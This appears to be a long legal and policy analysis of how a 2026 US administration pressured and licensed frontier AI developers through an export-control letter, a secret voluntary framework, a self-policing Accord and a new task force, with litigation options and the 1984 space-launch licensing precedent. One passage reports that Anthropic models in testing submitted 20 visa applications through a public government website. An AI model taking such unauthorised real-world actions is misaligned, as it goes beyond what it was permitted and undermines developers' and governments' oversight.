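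On July 8, after 12 days, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light for a broad launch. Two days later, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the government had given "nods" to the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their wide release.

Anthropic had been under a licence requirement and could have been prosecuted for ignoring it, whereas OpenAI had received a request that Executive Order 14409 did not oblige it to accept.

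At the House hearing in July, Rep. Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. He also said he expected the government to write more rules on model releases.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, around the order's deadline, but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether officials have kept to the order's terms. If they have, developers are free to refuse the framework, though a company that did so would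 still have to consider what Kessler had told Congress.

### The September Accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump also ordered officials that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and an internal team would check that the monitoring worked. An outside auditor or evaluator would make an independent assessment, and a committee of independent directors would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

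The companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, so two firms could pass very different audits. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and also described the approach as self-policing. The law firm compares the Accord to the voluntary safety commitments that Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord's statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, so the signatories knew they were not signing a law.

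A company that broke its promises would face no penalty under the Accord, but it might face one under consumer law. If a developer told the public that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had, the Federal Trade Commission would have an ordinary deception case. A case against a developer that openly left the Accord would be much harder to bring.

### The Super Intelligence Force

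Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social on October 4. This is nearly the simplest form of executive designation. According to dpa-AFX's *Trump Announces Task Force To Oversee AI Policy* (2026), the force's task is to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff.

Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Ferguson's commission can sue companies, but none of the four runs BIS, the only body that had required a licence for an AI model.

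On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that models it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website. The next day, the Force issued a statement that AI companies had to report and fix such incidents, calling this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Axios observed that the statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026).

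The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk and assigned Michael to build a reporting system. Two days later, Clayton said in a television interview that the government should be "the cop on the beat". But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he also said the Force was still considering mandatory reporting.

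The supposed obligation of October 9 had become a possible recommendation by October 17. A company would have been unwise to ignore the statement, because intelligence and defence officials had helped write it and Anthropic had recently spent weeks under an export control. Still, calling a report an obligation does not make it binding without a statute.

On December 3 administration officials met the six signatories and set dates for parts of the Accord. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and its board committee will "aim" to meet and review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) cites a White House statement for these dates.

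The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they do not change the Accord's legal status. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the Accord "nonbinding". If a signatory has no auditor on January 1, the Force can complain publicly or tell the president, but it cannot fine the company or stop it from training a model.

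### Voluntary cooperation or de facto licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps add up to one. He says the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He considers the export control on Anthropic an implicit threat to every other developer, and says OpenAI certainly took note.

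Adam Thierer, a critic of regulation at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, agrees with part of this. Lennett quotes his complaint, made on the day of the June order, about its "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'." Senator Bernie Sanders made the opposite complaint, that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans.

To argue that the arrangement is voluntary, the administration can cite Trump's disclaimer of mandatory licensing in the order, the Accord, which is a set of promises, and OpenAI's public statement that it was cooperating. A developer also has reasons to let the government test a model before release. Officials may find a flaw that its staff missed, and if someone later uses the model in an attack, the company can show that it was careful. If OpenAI waited 12 days only for those reasons, the wait was a partnership, and calling it "licensing"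 would be misleading.

The best test of whether a request is voluntary is probably what happens to a company that refuses. According to Sacks, officials made an informal request to Anthropic in June, the company refused, and a legally binding licence requirement followed. Two weeks later officials made an informal request to OpenAI, which agreed. Kessler, who controls the penalty, then told Congress that the same tools were available for companies that did not follow the voluntary pathway, which makes it hard to call such requests purely voluntary.

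This single case does not prove a general practice, though. Anthropic and the administration had been fighting since February over the company's Pentagon contracts, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted speculation that the government had targeted Anthropic because of this dispute. It also found no clear explanation of why the letter covered only Anthropic. If the letter came from a personal feud or one unusual jailbreak, other developers would have less reason to fear refusing. If a company openly refused to take part, then launched a covered frontier model and drew no official reaction, that would count strongly against Conner.

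His description fits June and July better than the administration's does. OpenAI changed its plans, waited, and launched broadly after officials approved, although no law required it to. That is de facto licensing in the ordinary sense. It is harder to say how far the practice continued after August, because the framework is secret and private consultations with the government leave little trace. Anthropic's 18 days under the export control were different because a formal legal requirement was in force.

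As a licensing system, this framework lacks most protections for applicants. The threshold is classified, and no published rule sets a deadline for a decision, requires the government to give reasons or provides an appeal. Conner worries that a president could use the framework to reward friends, for example by counting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. He cites no case in which this happened, but the framework's secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to find out if it did.

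Conner thinks another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos, and he wants Congress to create a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic took a similar position while its own models were offline. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair statutory process.

### Does any of this reach training?

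Nearly all of these measures concern finished models, and the only one that compelled a developer to do anything was an export control.

| Measure in 2026 | Legal force for a developer | Connection with training |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2) | None | A developer may ask for an assessment of a model under development |
| Commerce letter (June 12) | Binding on Anthropic until Commerce withdrew it | None directly; foreign staff lost access to two finished models |
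| Request about GPT-5.6 (June) | None, but with an export control as a possible threat | None |
| Framework (August) | Voluntary, according to the order behind it | Unpublished, but the order disclaims any licence for development |
| Accord (September 29) | None, apart from consumer law | Companies promise to monitor their own models during training |
| Demand for incident reports (October 9) | No stated penalty | It could cover incidents during training and testing |

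The Accord comes closest. The companies agreed to monitor a model "during training and deployment", especially for skills that could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. If tests halfway through a training run show that the model can break into well-defended networks, the Accord says the developer's internal team should make sure someone deals with the problem and its board committee should hear about it. But the company does not have to tell the government or stop the run, and it did not need anyone's approval to start.

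The incident reports could eventually give officials more information about training. Anthropic's visa applications came from models in testing, so the Force was already demanding to be told about events inside a developer's operations. A working reporting system would let the government learn of a dangerous model before its release. It would resemble Biden's reporting rule, but without a published threshold or a clear legal basis.

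Mayer Brown warned that the June 12 letter, read broadly, could also require a licence where foreign employees develop or maintain AI systems. But the letter applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's American staff could have kept training those models' successors throughout.

The Force may still propose something stronger. One of the three subjects it gave the science advisers is "model control and accountability", which is broad enough to include training. Its 120 days, counted from the adoption of its charter, end on February 12, 2027, and its recommendations will then go to the president.

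## How could a developer challenge a licence requirement?

If the commerce secretary ordered a US company not to begin its 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run without a licence, the company would probably ask a federal court to set the requirement aside before it started training. It could instead start without a licence and defend itself if the government prosecuted. No court has yet ruled on a licence for an AI model, so the best guide is a pair of lawsuits by Anthropic against the Pentagon, which tested most of the arguments a developer would use.

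Those lawsuits grew out of the February 2026 dispute over Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of its Claude models. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that one statute sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the designation under the other statute, along with both February announcements, in a federal district court in San Francisco. It won there on August 27 and lost in the D.C. Circuit on September 25.

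### Getting into court

A plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A developer that must get a licence could easily show this, because the requirement delays its training run and a judge can end the delay. The developer would not have to break the rule first if obeying were burdensome and disobeying risked a penalty. A developer that merely dislikes Executive Order 14409 has no such injury, since it can decline to take part.

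Customers can sometimes sue too. Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for litigators, sued in Washington on June 23, 2026, over the export control letter Commerce had sent to Anthropic. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes its claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, some of Legion's software developers were Canadians working from Canada, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". That was probably enough for standing, although the government could have replied that Anthropic itself switched the models off for everyone. A customer would find it harder to challenge a training licence, because the model would not exist yet and the customer would have no access to lose.

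The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets courts review only final agency action. Action is final when the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences. The president is not an "agency" under the Act, so a developer would sue the officials who carry out a presidential order. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon and eight other agencies had taken final action by ordering an end to their use of Anthropic's products. Five others, including the Commerce Department, had only taken steps toward doing so, and those five won on the claim under the Act.

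The government argued that Hegseth's social media announcement about contractors was not final because he plainly lacked the authority to issue such an order. Lin rejected this argument, reasoning that if a lack of authority put an action beyond review, courts could never stop officials from exceeding their powers. A training licence requirement would be final as soon as the secretary imposed it, whether by regulation or by letter, but naming a lead agency or circulating draft criteria would not be final.

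### Claims against the agency

**The agency exceeded its powers.** This would be the developer's best claim, since no existing statute clearly authorises a licence for domestic training. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) predicts that courts would immediately block a permit system without plausible statutory backing. Anthropic won this point against Hegseth's order to contractors because the government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported the order. That concession also weakens LawAI's idea of forbidding federal contractors to deal with developers that ignore safety terms, though a properly drafted procurement rule would be easier to defend than Hegseth's order, which was a social media post.

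Anthropic lost one version of this claim when it argued that Trump's own directive violated the separation of powers, citing several procurement statutes in passing. Judge Lin followed a 1994 Supreme Court ruling that a president does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding the authority a statute gives him. A developer would therefore do better to challenge the agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act, and to add a constitutional claim like the one in *Youngstown* if the president cited no statute.

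**The agency skipped notice and comment.** A licence requirement for every run above 10²⁶ FLOP would be a general rule, so the secretary would normally have to publish a proposal and take comments. The Act makes exceptions for good cause and for military and foreign affairs. This claim would not work against a letter to one company, because that is an individual order. A developer that won might gain only some months, because the agency could reissue the rule using the right procedure.

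**The decision was arbitrary.** An agency must consider the evidence and give its real reasons. The Pentagon's whole case against Anthropic was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the undersecretary negotiating the contract. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. The day after Hegseth made the designation final, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the stated security reasons were a pretext.

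A developer could use this claim against a rushed or unexplained refusal. It would be less useful against a licensing system as a whole, because the secretary could support a compute threshold with expert reports, and judges usually defer to agencies on technical and security predictions.

**The agency denied due process.** The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the government takes away a protected interest. Lin found such an interest in Anthropic's reputation combined with its right to compete for federal work. The company should have had notice and a chance to reply. A reply could have corrected Michael's memorandum, which assumed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company has no access to its models once the Pentagon has deployed them.

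The D.C. Circuit panel was more forgiving of the Pentagon's procedural lapses. According to the rehearing petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the panel considered them harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

Mark and Scher do not expect due process to be much of an obstacle to an approval system that Congress creates. They advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company halfway through a licensed training run would have a stronger right to a hearing than one applying for the first time.

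### What changes under export control law

The Export Control Reform Act exempts the functions that officials exercise under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections on rulemaking, sanctions and judicial review. A developer's options therefore depend heavily on which statute the government cites.

| Claim | Licence under an ordinary statute | Licence under the Export Control Reform Act |
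|---|---|---|
| Exceeded its powers | Available | Available only for a plain violation |
| No notice and comment | Available against general rules | Not available |
| Arbitrary decision | Available | Not available |
| Due process | Available | Available |
| First Amendment | Available | Available |

The D.C. Circuit applied the stricter test for excess of power in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), where a Chinese company challenged export restrictions that BIS had imposed over alleged forced labour. The company had to show that BIS had violated a "clear and mandatory" statutory command, and it failed. The agency will usually win under this test if the statute is ambiguous.

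Rasser reports that Legion argued no statute the government might cite, including the emergency powers act, gave Commerce the power to issue the directive. Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine. According to the Harvard Law Review, it argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which the emergency powers act exempts. But whether remote access counts as an export is unsettled, and Legion would have needed the judge to find the answer clear.

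In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, Legion asked the court to vacate the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week after the suit began, and Legion then dropped its claims, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). The court therefore made no ruling on exports, emergency powers or speech. Even a win for Legion would not have settled anything about training, because the case concerned access to finished models.

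A developer required to get an export licence for purely domestic training would have a better case than Legion did, because nothing crosses a border and the violation of the statute would be much clearer. The developer could also argue that the exemption does not apply, because it covers only functions under the export control law and licensing domestic training is not one of them.

The Defense Production Act gives the government less protection. It exempts its regulations from the ordinary rulemaking procedure but usually requires at least 30 days for comment, and it leaves judicial review in place.

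### Is training a model speech?

A developer could bring a First Amendment claim whatever statute the government cites. To win, it would have to show that requiring a training licence restricts speech and does so unconstitutionally.

A licence requirement is easiest to challenge where it covers **source code**. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. A federal district court agreed with him that code was speech, and in 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel reached the same conclusion about source code, the form that programmers read. Mark and Scher read that ruling as excluding object code, which only instructs a machine. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the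 rehearing never took place.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reached a similar result for Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that the government may have good reason to regulate what the code can do, and sent the case back to the lower court to be reconsidered under the relaxed rules. These cases would help a developer that wanted to publish its training code, but a training licence would restrict only running that code on a very large scale.

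Weights are harder to defend as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Nobody can read a trillion numbers as a statement. A developer could reply that the weights contain its choices about what the model should say or refuse to say, but they also let the model act, for example by breaking into a network.

**Outputs** probably have some protection. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people use a model to create, but not to give the model speech rights of its own. But a training licence applies before there are any outputs, so the developer would have to argue that the Constitution protects making a tool for speech as well as using it. The argument has some force, because a government that required a licence to build a printing press would be restricting the press.

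The government would reply that the licence regulates conduct. Training is a physical process that uses chips and electricity, and a FLOP threshold applies equally to a chatbot and a model that predicts protein shapes. Courts usually uphold such rules if they serve an important interest unrelated to expression and do not restrict much more speech than necessary. The reply seems convincing for a licence that depends on security against theft and tests for dangerous abilities. It would be much weaker if the regulator also asked whether a model's answers to political questions were acceptable.

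A licence requirement could still be constitutional even if training is speech. A prior restraint is a requirement or order that stops speech before it happens. Mark and Scher distinguish a "classic" prior restraint, such as a ban on publishing particular research, from an administrative one. The government can justify the classic kind only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think an approval system for models would probably be administrative, and courts accept that kind if it has enough safeguards.

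The Supreme Court described those safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to decide within a short fixed time, a court had to review any refusal promptly, and the censor had to prove that the film was unprotected. Congress could write similar protections into a training licence, but a letter from the commerce secretary that left a developer waiting indefinitely would have none of them.

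### When does a request become coercion?

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent a book wholesaler notices listing titles it found objectionable for young readers. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone. It thanked the wholesaler in advance for his cooperation but reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions, and a police officer visited to ask what he had done about the titles. He stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though he had been legally free to ignore the notices.

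In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to be lenient about insurance-law violations at Lloyd's of London if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but may not threaten it in order to suppress speech. To distinguish persuasion from threats, courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

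The request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 meets part of this test. Commerce had just used its power over exports against Anthropic, so OpenAI had reason to take the request seriously. Kessler warned Congress only after OpenAI had agreed to the delay. Officials' private statements to the company have not been made public.

OpenAI would also have had to show that releasing a model is speech, because both precedents protect expression. If it isn't speech, a developer would have to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which a request often does not count as final agency action. Informal pressure can therefore be harder to challenge than a formal licence, even when it has the same effect.

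Companies that comply rarely sue. OpenAI's limited launch lasted 12 days, so a judge would probably have had nothing left to stop by the time a case was ready. OpenAI would also have been suing a major customer. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, observes that federal contractors dispute terms but rarely give up government work. Agencies can favour bidders that join the voluntary framework, and she thinks a challenge might reach the published contract terms but not the classified benchmark behind them. According to Just Security, the largest developers may welcome such arrangements because they help write the rules and can keep out smaller competitors.

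If a developer doesn't sue, others may. In *Bantam Books*, the wholesaler complied and four publishers sued. In June 2026 Anthropic told reporters that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the export dispute, but Legion went to court.

### The supply chain rulings

Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising the Pentagon's position on AI. The same reasoning would apply to a training licence. If an official refused a licence because the developer's chief executive had criticised the president, the refusal would be unlawful even if training itself were not speech. The developer would need evidence of that motive, and few officials provide as much as Trump and Hegseth did.

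The judge also held that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under the first statute, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She permanently blocked the designation and the February orders. The Pentagon may still choose other suppliers, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label*. Her ruling was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit decided the case before it.

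The second statute is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the majority applied this language to the way Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and did not require a bad motive. The panel rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims but said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and that, in her view, the statute did not cover a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions.

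The courts had also differed on whether to block the government's measures while the cases were pending. Lin did so in March, within weeks of the suit, but the D.C. Circuit refused in April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals court's comparison of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. A developer denied interim relief while its training run was on hold could win its case a year later but have fallen behind its competitors by then.

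On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18.

Neither case was about permission to train a model. Lin's ruling limits how the government may punish a developer. The D.C. Circuit's ruling, if it stands, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier because of restrictions the supplier has trained into its model. Other frontier developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so they could face the same treatment. But the designation applies only to Pentagon work, so Anthropic can still train its next model with the same restrictions and sell it to everyone else.

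## How have executive arrangements become statutory powers?

A court can set aside a licence requirement that has no statute behind it, and a later president can cancel one created by executive order. Congress can remove both risks by passing a law, and it has done so for several arrangements that presidents began on their own. The arrangement most like an AI training licence is the one for commercial space launches. Ronald Reagan named a lead agency for them in February 1984, and Congress gave that agency the power to issue licences that October.

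### Codification, ratification and replacement

Congress can bring an executive arrangement into statute by three routes, and a single act may use more than one of them.

Congress can codify an executive arrangement by writing it into law, which gives the existing body a firmer legal basis. It can also ratify what officials have already done, which can save past decisions that a court might otherwise overturn. In October 1984, Congress ratified every reorganisation plan that presidents had put into effect, after the Supreme Court's 1983 decision on legislative vetoes had left the plans open to challenge. Finally, Congress can replace the executive arrangement, or the borrowed power that supported it, with its own scheme.

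Suppose the commerce secretary refused a developer permission for a training run in March, relying only on an executive order, and Congress passed a licensing law in November. If the law only codified the order, the secretary could refuse the next application, but the March refusal would still lack legal authority. Congress would have to ratify that refusal to make it valid. Even then, Congress could not make it a crime for the developer to have gone ahead with the run in the meantime, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. If Congress instead replaced the order, the developer might have to apply to a different agency under different criteria.

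### Permission to launch a private rocket

On September 9, 1982, the Houston company Space Services launched its Conestoga I rocket from Matagorda Island, Texas. *Space Commercialization and the New Entrepreneurs* (Michaud, 1986) calls the short suborbital flight the first successful test of a privately financed American launch vehicle. Getting the government's permission had taken six months and $250,000 in legal fees.

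No statute provided for private launches. Between 1963 and 1982, according to the FAA's *Origins of the Commercial Space Industry*, American manufacturers built expendable rockets (which fly only once) solely under contract to NASA or the Defense Department. (The FAA is the Federal Aviation Administration, part of the Transportation Department.) But the Outer Space Treaty required the United States to authorise private activity in space, so officials relied on laws that Congress had written for other purposes. An interagency working group described the procedure in September 1983, in a report that survives in the CIA's *Background for 16 November 1983 Cabinet Council on Commerce and Trade Meeting* (1983). A company needed three main approvals:

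- An arms export licence from the State Department. Rockets were on the Munitions List, and exporting anything on the list without a licence was a crime. The rules defined an export as sending a listed item out of the country "in any manner", and the department decided that a launch into space met the definition.
- An experimental radio licence from the Federal Communications Commission. The company needed radio frequencies to track its rocket and to destroy it if it went off course.
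- An exemption from the FAA, whose rules otherwise barred rockets from controlled airspace and from flying within 1,500 feet of people or property unconnected with the launch.

Many more agencies had a say than issued permits. Before granting an export licence, the State Department consulted the Defense Department, the director of central intelligence, the arms control agency, NASA and sometimes the Commerce Department. Reagan later spoke of 17 agencies, and another FAA history counts 18 agencies and 22 statutes for the Conestoga flight. These agency totals probably include every office that a company had to satisfy or another office had to consult.

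Like the Commerce Department in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the State Department relied on a real prohibition in export law but applied the word "export" to something unusual. The State Department's reading was easier to defend, because a rocket physically leaves the country and the weights of a hosted model do not.

### Commerce or Transportation?

Congress took up the problem before the White House did. Space Services was considering a launch site in Hawaii and contacted Rep. Daniel Akaka, who represented the state. His aide Diana Hoyt drafted a bill that would give companies a single point of contact in the government, and he introduced it in December 1982 and again in January 1983. Akaka wanted the Commerce Department to take the lead, while a Senate bill by Ernest Hollings would have given that role to the FAA.

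On May 16, 1983, Reagan announced his own policy, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *Announcement of United States Government Support for Private Sector Commercial Operations* (1983). It made the State Department the government's "focal point" for companies seeking approval until the president chose a permanent lead agency. Officials would judge test flights from private sites case by case, "using existing licensing authority and procedures". This executive designation changed very little in law. The State Department could already refuse an export licence, and it now also served as the companies' point of contact for other agencies.

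Reagan also set up the working group, with chairmen from the State Department and NASA, and told it to recommend the permanent lead agency. The group first favoured NASA, which asked to drop out because it also ran the space shuttle, which competed with the private rockets. Commerce and Transportation then put themselves forward.

Commerce cited its close relations with business and its lack of existing space regulations to defend. It argued that when an agency both promotes and regulates an industry, regulation tends to take priority over promotion. Transportation replied that it had experience deregulating airlines, railways and trucking. Three of its agencies, including the FAA, would help regulate launch sites in any case, and it thought they would respond better to their own department than to another one.

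The working group found both departments suitable and left the choice to the president. Launch companies leaned towards Commerce, according to Michaud, and intelligence officials gave it "a slight edge" in the talking points they prepared for their director.

Reagan chose Transportation at a cabinet council meeting on November 16, 1983. Administration witnesses were due to testify the next day on H.R. 3942, a new version of Akaka's bill that still named Commerce. According to The Space Review's *Congress and commerce in the final frontier (part 1)*, after the White House budget office objected to the bill, the House had put off final action until Reagan decided. The House subcommittee then heard from Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole and redrafted the bill to put her department in charge.

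So the president could not give Transportation a licensing power, but he largely determined that Transportation would get it. An early designation of an AI regulator could have the same effect on a bill already before Congress. This would be less likely if the committees distrusted the president's choice. Even in 1984, Transportation's campaign in Congress met a mixed reception at first.

The working group also argued about how much a lead agency could do without a new law. Every member except NASA believed that the lead agency needed no legislation to encourage and facilitate launches, or to see other agencies' confidential information for use within the government. NASA thought a right to such information might intrude on powers Congress had given the other agencies, and so might need a statute. NASA also had a commercial motive, because it was bidding for launch contracts and kept its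 bids secret.

Nobody proposed transferring the permits by presidential order. The group agreed in its report that the lead agency's powers would not "diminish or abrogate" the legal authority of any other agency.

### The order's text and later accounts of it

*Executive Order 12465* (Reagan, 1984), signed on February 24, designated the Transportation Department as the lead agency for "encouraging and facilitating" commercial launches by American companies. The secretary was to perform the functions listed in its second section "to the extent permitted by law and subject to the availability of appropriations".

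The licences Reagan mentioned in that list were all to come from other agencies, and the order did not authorise the secretary to grant or refuse permission for a launch. She was to help speed up the other agencies' decisions, collect the paperwork, press for consistent treatment of applicants and suggest ways to simplify the process. Those agencies had to give her information about relevant regulatory actions and set timetables for handling applications, but they kept their existing powers. The order gave companies no rights that they could enforce against the government.

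At the signing ceremony, Reagan (1984) said that companies that had dealt with 17 agencies would from then on "only have to get in touch with the Department of Transportation". Dole (1984), in *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole*, promised "one stop service". They were right that companies could send their forms to one department, but wrong to imply that only that department could refuse them.

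The FAA history of the industry's origins reports that the order made Transportation the lead agency for "encouraging, facilitating, and licensing" launches, but the designation Reagan signed does not contain the word "licensing." A 2018 U.S. Senate committee report lists only the first two functions, and the other FAA history says Congress made the department responsible for licensing. The origins history also places Reagan's space policy of July 4, 1982 in the middle of the debate over the launch bills, although Akaka did not introduce the first of them until that December.

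The mistake is easy to make because the department did start licensing launches soon afterwards. But a reader who relied on this mistaken history could conclude that a president had once created a licensing power over private industry by order, and might cite it as a precedent for AI.

The old permit requirements remained in place for another 14 months, until the U.S. Congress' *Commercial Space Launch Act* (1984) took effect on April 28, 1985. During that time, a company that wanted to launch a rocket still needed an export licence from the State Department, a radio licence from the communications commission and clearance from the FAA. Dole did oversee the FAA, but its power over airspace came from a 1958 aviation statute, not from the order.

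One launch took place in this period, on August 3, 1984, when the California company Starstruck fired its Dolphin rocket from the ocean near San Clemente Island. The Department of Transportation had been the lead agency for five months and could have helped the company with its applications, but it had no launch licence to issue.

The order was more useful for building an organisation. By the day Reagan signed it, Dole had created an Office of Commercial Space Transportation within her own office and put Jennifer Dorn in charge. Dole also planned an industry advisory committee. When the Act became law, the department therefore had a director and eight months of dealings with companies and other agencies. In his signing statement, Reagan (1984) thanked Dole and Dorn for preparing for their new responsibilities.

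### What Congress added

The House passed the launch bill in June 1984, and the Senate passed an amended version on October 9. By then both chambers broadly accepted Reagan's choice of department. The Space Review reports that they wanted that choice written into statute so that no president could redirect or restructure the arrangement, and that the industry agreed. Reagan signed the Act on October 30.

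The Act supplied what the order had lacked:

| Part of a licensing regime | Executive order, February 1984 | Act, October 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | None | Nobody may launch from the United States without a licence; the rule also covers many launches by Americans abroad |
| Decision-maker | Transportation coordinates, while other agencies decide | The transportation secretary decides |
| Criteria | Those in other agencies' laws | Public safety, property, national security and foreign policy |
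| Penalty | None | Up to $100,000 for each violation, with each day counted separately |
| Money | Existing funds | Up to $4 million authorised for fiscal 1985 |
| Appeal | No enforceable rights | A formal hearing, then review by a court |

Two short clauses in the Act did most to simplify the process. One provided that a company needed no other agency's approval to launch a rocket or run a launch site, except where the Act required it. The other provided that a launch no longer counted as an export. Together they ended the State Department's licence for launches, which Reagan's order had left in place.

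Other agencies kept some influence. The Federal Communications Commission still licensed radio frequencies, and the Commerce Department controlled private satellites that photograph the Earth. Satellites and other payloads had to meet existing federal requirements. The transportation secretary had to consult the Defense Department on national security and the State Department on foreign policy. Requirements from other federal laws became conditions of the single licence, though the secretary could drop any she found unnecessary.

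The secretary also had to decide on each application within 180 days, and if she had not decided after 120 days, she had to tell the company what was delaying it. In return, a licensed company had to carry insurance and admit government observers to its launch site and to the factories that assembled its rocket. The secretary could suspend a licence immediately if safety or national security required it, and the suspension stayed in force during any appeal.

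Congress had moderated the bill before passing it. The version of H.R. 3942 that Akaka introduced in September 1983 would have given the secretary only 90 days to decide and punished unlicensed launches with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The final Act included only civil penalties.

Congress used two of the three routes. It codified Reagan's choice of department and replaced the State Department's export licence with a new launch licence. It had nothing to ratify because Reagan had not used the order to restrict anyone.

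The statute also made the launch office harder to move. In August 1995 the Transportation Department announced that the office would transfer to the FAA, which is part of the same department, on October 1. According to the FAA, the transfer had to wait until Congress approved it in a spending law, which Bill Clinton signed on November 15.

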